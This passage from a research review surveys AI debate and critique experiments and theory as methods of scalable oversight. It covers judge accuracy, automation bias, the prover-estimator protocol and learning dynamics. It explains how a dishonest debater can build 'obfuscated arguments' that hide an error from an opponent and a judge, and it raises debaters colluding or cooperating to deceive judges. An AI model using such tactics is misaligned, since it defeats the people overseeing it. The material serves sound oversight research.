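| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
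| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight rows as successes for debate because they compare it with consultancy, in which the generator defends its answer to the judge. But in mathematics, consultancy lowered every judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 alone, 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after a debate, so the debate did no better than showing it the bare answer. For a developer deciding whether to add a critic, the relevant comparison is between the judge alone and the judge given one critique. The critique raised the judge's score by 14 to 19 points in three rows and by 7 in a fourth, and changed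 it by between −2.3 and +2.3 points in the other four.

Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge wrongly accepted 16.0% of all answers after consultancy and 8.7% after debate. About 26% of the answers were wrong, so the false acceptance rate fell from roughly 61% to 33%. The judge rejected correct answers about as often after debate as after consultancy.

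Claude Opus 4.5 benefited differently. Working alone, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles, most of which it could not solve. Critiques that agreed with these solutions helped it accept them. The correct answers it rejected fell from 21.0% to 0.8% of all answers, while the wrong answers it accepted rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

### The critic's advantage over the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only if it offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

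The two programming pairs that gained nothing, mentioned in the first section, had critics without this edge. Ability at the task did not predict who benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but benefited a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of the programming problems and did not benefit.

It was also not enough for checking to be easier than solving. In all five original pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems and giving the right verdict on 76–91% of the answers. Saunders and colleagues relied on this advantage when they argued that a model could usefully criticise its own work. But a judge can have the same advantage, and a judge that checks as well as the critic gains little from the critique.

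The researchers tested this by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, so that one model filled all three roles. They also tried a simpler prompt for each judge.

| Judge | Prompt | Judge alone | With one critique | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 4.6 |
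| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 5.7 |

The score with a critique barely changes from row to row, so almost all of the variation in the gain from critiques comes from how well the judge does alone. A weak judge or a bad prompt therefore makes the critic look more valuable.

The bottom two rows come closest to a setting where no model has an advantage over the others. The critique still added about five points, perhaps because a second reading by the same model with a different prompt catches some mistakes the first missed. Full debate did less well against consultancy in this setting, leading by 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one. The 1.9-point lead could be due to chance.

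A prompt that suits one judge may not suit another. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and work through an example before deciding. This sometimes led the smaller Qwen judge to invent bugs. It rejected one correct program, which both the generator and the critic had endorsed, by claiming that a line would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above prevented that. Yet removing these instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in all four formats, at least partly because more of its verdicts were then badly formatted.

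### Checking an objection or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning to see how they used critiques. Among other things, Opus noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the rule again. The table shows how often judges did so when their verdicts were correct.

| Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
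|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three judges, which benefited from a critic, checked 78–100% of the time in every format. The other two checked much less often when they read a critic's opinion, and often just summarised each side's claims.

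In one useful exchange, the programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The program rejected s only if it was below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. (With three nodes, one subtree contains all three and the other two contain one each, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.) Working alone, the Qwen judge tried the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic argued that the lower bound was wrong, the judge worked out the bound itself, wrote a new test case and found the failure.

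The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0 but misstated what the program printed. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

These rates are limited evidence that judges check for themselves, because they cover only correct verdicts and no person checked the reviewing model's labels. In June, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall on programming was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They now think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic being a better classifier than the judge, which is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. The same judge appeared to do its own checking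 in 97% of its correct verdicts after a critique, but a judge can write out a long check that merely follows the critic to the critic's conclusion.

The drop in recall probably overstates the judge's dependence on the critic, since the questions that fool a critic tend to be harder for the judge too. The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. When a commenter raised this possibility, the researchers thought it likely and said they would test judges from other families.

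The experiment also cannot separate the two conditions, because each of the original five pairs met either both or neither. It therefore doesn't show whether a judge that checks carefully would gain from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would gain from a much better critic. Elasky and colleagues describe their rule as a hypothesis supported by five pairs. They suggest that developers measure both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic.

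### What the rebuttals added

Further rounds of argument hardly changed the judges' verdicts. On the three pairs that originally benefited, Elasky and colleagues found that a full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict on 94–99% of answers. For the larger Qwen pair, the full debate used about twice as many tokens per problem as the single critique (60,300 compared with 30,600).

The rebuttals did sway the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. On programming, they moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but did not make it noticeably more accurate. On mathematics, its macro-F1 was five points lower after a full debate than after one critique.

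A reply should be most useful when the critique is spurious, because the generator can explain what the critic got wrong. One critic rejected a correct program after leaving out a step that updated a counter when tracing it. The generator pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. A careful judge could have checked the program and seen that the generator was right.

Critics rejected correct answers fairly rarely, in 3.0–10.7% of the programming debates and under 2% of the puzzle debates. Wrong critics had far more often endorsed a wrong answer, which gave the generator no reason to correct the critic. The experiment therefore had few spurious critiques for rebuttals to expose, so it was a weak test of whether rebuttals are useful. It also doesn't show whether rebuttals help during training, or how they would perform against a critic that was trying to deceive the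 judge, where in theory they should matter more.

Giving the judge more to read did not produce the same benefit. In a preliminary programming test, two independent consultants each defended its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. This rules out the idea that any extra text would help, but it does not show whether a critic beats a second opinion from the judge itself, because the second consultant is another advocate.

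### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

In the comments on the June post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to scoring judges by macro-F1. Judges tend to agree with a consultant, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when a judge is only guessing.

The objection is easy to check. Suppose half of the answers are correct and a judge accepts a random share q of them. Its F1 is q / (q + 0.5) for correct answers and (1 − q) / (1.5 − q) for wrong ones. A judge that flips a coin scores 0.50 on both, so its macro-F1 is 0.50. One that accepts 90% at random scores 0.64 and 0.17, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Both judges are at chance, yet one is ten points ahead. (The commenter put the second score at 0.18, which exaggerates the problem.)

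Elasky and colleagues replied that the judges' actual acceptance rates were too similar for this to matter much. In the larger Qwen pair's programming debates, 73.7% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 79.0% after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges accepting answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so guessing accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap.

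They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, introduced in the first section. J is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it accepts. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five of the eight rows. Balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) / 2, rose by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes and by about 6 points in the two mathematics successes.

Ordinary accuracy rose less, by 8 to 11 points in the original three and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in mathematics. The gains were smaller because most of the generators' answers were correct, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would already have been right most of the time. The commenter was right about the score, but the gains over consultancy are real.

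Mistakes in the answer key can cause more serious trouble. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges' false acceptance rate was 90% after debate and 30% when they saw the answer alone. They traced this to errors in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions specified a series of dates including both the first and last day, but the test was written for a series one entry shorter. Both models followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, which counted as a false acceptance. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

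Grading mathematics problems only by their final answer has a related weakness, because a solution with faulty reasoning can still be marked correct. In May, the researchers gave this as their reason for leaving such problems out, so the mathematics results they added in June deserve less weight than the other five rows.

### A critic that is free to agree

The same commenter made a more basic objection, that a critic allowed to agree with the generator is not an adversary. The experiment then tests "a scaffolded grader", a better way of prompting models to mark answers, and reveals little about models with opposing aims.

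Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their debates were not adversarial. They wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, in which the generator defends an answer it chose itself, and thought that making either side argue for something it believed false would distort the result. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had let only one debater choose its side and made the other oppose it.

Much of Claude Opus 4.5's improvement came from critics that endorsed correct solutions, which they could not have done if they had been required to object. When the critic is honest, its agreement also gives the judge a reason to trust the answer, because it would have reported any flaws it found. The 1 − r reward described earlier favours constant objection, so the judge would learn much less from an objection by a critic trained on it.

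The objection is less damaging for critique assistance than for debate, because a cooperative critic that reads an answer and gives an opinion is much closer to what a developer would deploy today. But the experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which the critic shares the generator's stake in the verdict. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of their critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A developer would keep a weaker judge because they trust it more than the critic, but a judge that mostly copies the critic gives little protection against a critic that is wrong or biased.

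For future training, the researchers propose to reward or penalise the two sides when they disagree and give them nothing when they agree, unless they agree on a wrong answer, in which case both are penalised. This penalty would discourage collusion, but it can only be applied if someone knows the answer is wrong or the judge overrules both models.

### People who know the AI is usually right

Human judges have their own reason to defer, since they often know that the AI is more accurate than they are. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied two tendencies that follow from this. Automation bias is assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the wider tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing beliefs.

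In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. People could get the same result by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, so it doesn't by itself show that they can oversee the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on both those 40 and the other 60. The person would get 40 + 42 = 82 right, beating the model's 70, without catching any of the model's errors on the other 60. This strategy no longer improves on the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows.

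The transcripts fit this explanation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at general knowledge questions and found that people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so this does not show that talking to the model did harm. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about a long story, which people could not have answered from memory.

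In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Others also read a short argument for each option, written by the model, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The opposing arguments may therefore have prevented some bad decisions to overrule the model, but they did not help people outperform it.

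In the main experiment, which gave participants far more time, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked for several weeks through 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. They gave a first estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, researched it online and then gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, whose answers were meant to help them check its argument.

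The guidance gave no overall advantage, although the study had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four correct answers out of 48. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and a single set of conditions. A list of research questions is also weaker than a critique, because it does not claim that anything is wrong. But the result shows why a judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will be 95% accurate, yet their false acceptance rate is 100% and J is zero. To establish that a critique improves oversight, an experiment has to show that people reject more of the wrong answers, not just that they agree with a good model.

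### People and AI models as judges of debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. In consultancy, a single copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it. Judges gave an answer before and after the debate or consultancy.

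| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Reading a debate made people significantly more accurate. Reading a single advocate changed more minds than a debate did and raised people's confidence more, but it didn't make them more accurate, because about as many people switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

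The comparison between the two groups is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. People in the debate group started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points above the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Those who started with a false belief about the general subject improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but still scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

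Carro and colleagues also put people into groups of three after the fact and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debates to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but not more accurate.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same kind of debate.

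| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. For a fairer comparison with people, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false, though neither change was statistically significant. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%.

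The instructions may be part of the problem. They told the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

Panels of AI judges helped only when they combined different models. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% during discussion. The judges on these mixed panels were also assigned different personas, which may explain some of the improvement.

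The researchers assigned the sides in these debates, and one side was always right. A judge who sees both cases can compare them, while a judge with a critique sees an answer and a reason to doubt it. The study had no condition with a single written critique, so the human result supports hearing an opposing case but does not show that people needed a full debate to benefit.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

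Most debate experiments before 2024 used questions about long stories. According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate on such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had the story and the judge did not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with language models as debaters. Weaker judges benefited from debates between stronger models, and more so when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters.

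Kenton and colleagues then tested tasks in which the judge could see everything, including mathematics, programming and logic. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability is moderate, but their human judges, who presumably faced the widest gap, benefited more than most of the AI judges.

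What debaters contribute depends on whether the judge can see the full text. In the story experiments, the judge has not read the story and needs evidence from it. Two opponents will quote the passages that favour each side, while a lone consultant can leave out whatever contradicts its answer. A judge who already has the whole program or proof usually needs a reason to look at a particular line. As Elasky and colleagues point out, some of the gains in the story experiments may therefore reflect better access to evidence rather than better checking.

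A critic who had read the story could also quote the passage that the consultant left out, so an experiment that compares debate only with consultancy cannot separate the benefit of hearing any objection from the benefit of hearing the two sides continue to argue. Elasky and colleagues separated them by testing a single critique as well as a full debate, and the critique accounted for nearly all of the gain. But their judges could see everything relevant, and their critics had no reason to mislead. If a critic could quote selectively from a text that the judge had never read, the generator's reply might be the judge's only way of learning what the critic had left out.

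## The theoretical case for debate between equals, and its limits

In the experiments above, nobody had trained the critic to win, and a single critique did nearly as well as a full debate. The case for debate depends on what training would do to both models. Irving and colleagues based it on the premise that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an opponent is likely to expose a false answer, so the generator's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the premise as an empirical claim, which may hold for only some questions and judges.

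Debate is meant to have two sides of about equal strength and a weaker judge. Irving and colleagues want the sides to be equal because a much stronger generator could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they suggest using the same weights for both. Having a critic no better than the generator is therefore intended in debate, although it is a worry in critique assistance.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

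Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a program that runs quickly, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and ask which questions the judge would decide correctly if both debaters played perfectly.

| What the judge sees | When the answer wins | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge can work out the answer | P |
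| An answer | The judge can confirm it | NP |
| An answer and one objection | No possible objection defeats it | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | Every objection has a reply that survives all further objections | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The third row represents critique assistance with a perfect critic. Most computer scientists believe that each class in the table contains problems that are not in the class above it, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, one critique extends what a judge can supervise, and further turns extend it more.

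A small version of an example from the 2018 paper shows how a long exchange can help. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,024, and the generator claims 173 when the correct answer is 172. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173, so it claims 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. The true counts are 97 and 75, so the critic challenges the upper half. The generator splits that range in two, the critic again picks a half with a false count, and after ten halvings the dispute is over a single number. The judge only has to check a few sums and test whether that number is prime.

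If the generator had answered 172 and given true counts throughout, the critic would have had no false half to pick. But the critic wins only because it can tell which half is wrong. That is easy below 1,024 but infeasible for numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem covers those numbers only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### What debate adds to a critique

Opposed rewards give the critic an incentive to object, which addresses the concern that it might notice a flaw and not report it. This incentive has to last, though, and Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both sides learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they have none to practise on, and then lose to a side that starts lying again.

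Letting the generator reply to critiques addresses the doubt about spurious ones. In one of their examples, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who saw only the objection would have rejected a good answer.

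Narrowing the dispute helps a judge who could not follow the whole argument. But the judge must still judge the last step correctly, and in advanced mathematics that step may contain terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and leave the question of whether people can judge such steps correctly to experiments.

None of these additions supplies knowledge that both sides lack. Suppose the generator and the critic both wrongly believe that an insurer divides a yearly premium by 365 even in leap years. The critic has an incentive to object to the generator's program, but it will object to something other than this error. The debate can then narrow to a correct line, which the generator can defend, and the judge may end up more confident in the program than before.

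Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. This helps when a model can detect its own ignorance, but when both models share a blind spot, neither detects any uncertainty to admit.

### Obfuscated arguments

A critic may also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this happened when people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. The paper called these obfuscated arguments.

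Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false step. The critic therefore has to pick a step to challenge at random, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge finds that step correct. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because the critic would have to guess which half contains the false step ten times in a row, which also happens about once in 1,000 attempts.

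In training, a generator rewarded for winning would receive 0.999 on average for this false answer and 1 for a correct answer with a sound argument. That 0.001 difference would disappear if the judge made even occasional mistakes. Adding a reply or another round does not help, because the missing information is the location of the error.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer look well supported. The debater never needs to know which assumptions are false, so a generator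 could learn this style of argument because it earns reward, without planning to hide an error.

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find a factor means little. They could not find a similar weakness in the physics arguments. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest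 side.

#### The same argument with a single critique

In critique assistance, the critic could name one of the 1,000 steps at random, and it would be right as rarely as in debate. It could also write that there is a mistake somewhere that it can't find. The judge can't check this claim, and a critic could make the same claim about a sound argument. The judge will therefore reject correct answers if it believes such warnings and accept false ones if it ignores them.

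Debate may make the critic's suspicion less useful. A critic rewarded with 1 − r has a reason to say it suspects every long argument, so its warnings carry no information. A critic rewarded for accurate verdicts could report how confident it is. Saunders and colleagues' summarising model could sometimes tell that an answer was poor without being able to say why, so such suspicions may well be informative. But a judge who acted on them would be trusting the critic instead of checking its objection.

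Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can show an argument is reliable only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be short relative to the available computing power, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are false. For example, if at least 100 steps of a 1,000-step argument had to be false for its conclusion to be wrong, 44 random checks would miss every false step less than 1% of the time. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power can help the judge solve only problems in the class MA, roughly those whose solutions come with a proof short enough to write out and check quickly.

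They also doubt that debate suits knowledge a model has learned from patterns in data. Human experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even if they could never write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In one of its protocols, the generator writes out every step of its argument, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This looks much like critique assistance with opposed rewards and a strict limit on what the judge may consider.

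The honest side in a debate can provably win with little more work than the computation in question takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

To get this guarantee, they assume that somebody could check the whole argument step by step, and that both models can accurately predict what a person would say about any step. A critic that can make these predictions can go through all 1,000 steps of the earlier example and find the false one. The protocol therefore avoids obfuscation by admitting only arguments in which the critic can recognise a false step when it reads one.

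A second version allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose a generator is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of its methods. It states a 75% probability that a person would call the study clearly flawed. If the critic disputes this, human raters vote, and the generator wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of votes needed depends on how much small changes in such probabilities could alter the final conclusion, but not on the length of the review. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would need millions of votes even in favourable cases, although proofs of this kind seldom aim for the lowest possible number.

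The paper leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of step, and training on a judge's verdicts tends to reinforce such errors. Length is another obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI could check but far too long for an AI to write out in a form a person could check. A debate could then explore only part of the argument, and the critic would again have to know which part to examine.

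### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer require the critic to find the false step. The generator, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The generator then picks one and says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

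The generator gains an amount equal to the critic's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses that amount if it named the wrong direction. The critic's reward is the negative of the generator's. The protocol measures the error by comparing the critic's probabilities with one another until the last round, when it uses a human judgement for the comparison.

Suppose the obfuscated argument is short enough to debate in a single round. The critic gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, while maintaining that one of them is false. If the generator picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. Its average gain is

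0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

In ordinary debate, the same argument won 999 times out of 1,000. The critic still doesn't know where the error is, but that no longer helps the generator.

The paper proves that for every generator there is a critic that keeps the generator's gains from dishonesty close to zero. This critic needs more computing power than the generator, but it can work by repeatedly using the generator's own abilities, so a copy of the generator with more time could in principle be enough. The computation required grows by a factor of 8 with each extra claim in a split, so a real debate would have to divide the 1,000 steps into layers.

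#### When a correct argument loses

The generator can count on winning with a correct answer only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable. The first condition means that this protocol doesn't supply missing knowledge either. The paper defines stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

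Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to change the conclusion that most studies find the drug works, so ρ is 4. For a correct proof in which all 1,000 steps must be true, ρ is 1,000. A critic could give each step a 0.1% chance of being false and claim that the whole proof fails. The generator would gain only 0.001 by correcting any one of these estimates.

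The protocol may reject sound but delicate arguments because it can't tell them apart from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections to avoid false acceptances. This tradeoff suits conclusions based on many pieces of uncertain evidence better than it suits long proofs.

Even a stable, correct argument is guaranteed only a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of layers. With ρ equal to 4 and three layers, that is 1/256, and training would have to detect differences of that size. The theory is also still changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

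### Learning to debate

These guarantees apply to debaters that already play well, or to a critic that responds well to whatever the generator does, and training may not produce either. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models with the prover-estimator protocol and found that the models exploited the critic's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses the learning itself. In its model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. They see the judge's verdict each time but never the correct answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the generator gives along the way.

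Suppose each side tries to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. The critic's worst case is a generator that is always right and whose arguments are unbeatable. The critic then loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard a critic that agrees with everything is as good as any other.

Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which this causes lasting errors. The same question comes up in every round, and the generator can use one of two arguments. If it uses the strong argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever the critic says, but if it uses the weak one, the judge announces whichever answer the critic supports. The critic always supports the generator's answer. One time in four, the generator starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and because it then never loses, it never changes its answer. On average, at least a quarter of all answers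 are wrong, however long training continues.

They suggest minimising the critic's regret instead, which is the number of rounds it lost minus the number that no critic could have won. In the example, this gives the critic a reason to support the opposite answer, and the generator makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over all of training. More generally, the number of wrong answers can't exceed the two sides' combined regret. However, a developer can't measure this regret directly, because that requires knowing which answers were correct.

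Practical training usually rewards a critic for beating the generator it faces, not for its worst-case performance, so a critic that agreed with everything would soon miss rewards it could have won. The result is a warning about what a proof must assume more than a prediction of how reinforcement learning will go, but it does show that opposed rewards alone don't guarantee that the critic learns to object.

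#### Cooperation and unreliable judges

Debaters can also learn more slowly when they compete than when they cooperate. In another constructed example, debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Some questions force the generator to guess which argument will survive, so even the best generator may lose half of its rounds. A generator judged only by that worst case can guess on the easy questions too without being judged worse. But cooperation works here because both debaters share the goal of learning the correct answer, and nobody can assume that of a critic with a stake in the verdict.

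False verdicts from a judge can do more harm in debate than false labels do in ordinary online learning. In online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, and k false labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes. Debaters see only verdicts, and if the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some kinds of judge k false verdicts raise the number of mistakes in proportion to k × d. Lechner and colleagues give a method that keeps the average number of mistakes at or below 16 × k × d. The proportional increase is a worst case, but training a generator to persuade is likely to steer it toward the judge's errors.

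### A judge weaker than the debaters

The theory leaves open how far a judge can fall behind the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this for debate and three other games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The researchers gave models separate scores for each role, using the Elo system from chess, in which

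chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

They then compared these scores with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not defeat the judge more often. One would hope for this when the two sides are matched, since a stronger advocate for the false answer faces a stronger advocate for the true one. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth set performance in both roles changed little with ability.

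An overseer 400 points behind in general ability had an estimated 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate, compared with 9.4–13.5% in the other games. In chess, a player 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time. The debate estimate is high by comparison, but it isn't reassuring, since a judge who tossed a coin between two sides would also be right half the time. The figures come from a model of how overseers might be chained together, each supervising a slightly stronger system, and the success rates fall further as the systems become stronger.

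The formula gives even odds only if the judge and debaters have equal scores for the game. Equal general ability does not guarantee equal scores, because a game may favour one role. Since the debaters' scores hardly changed with ability, replacing strong debaters with ones no more capable than the judge should make little difference, whereas a better judge should help.

The capability gap in this experiment is between the judge and the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a critic could fall behind the generator before debate stopped working. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

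### What a safety case would need

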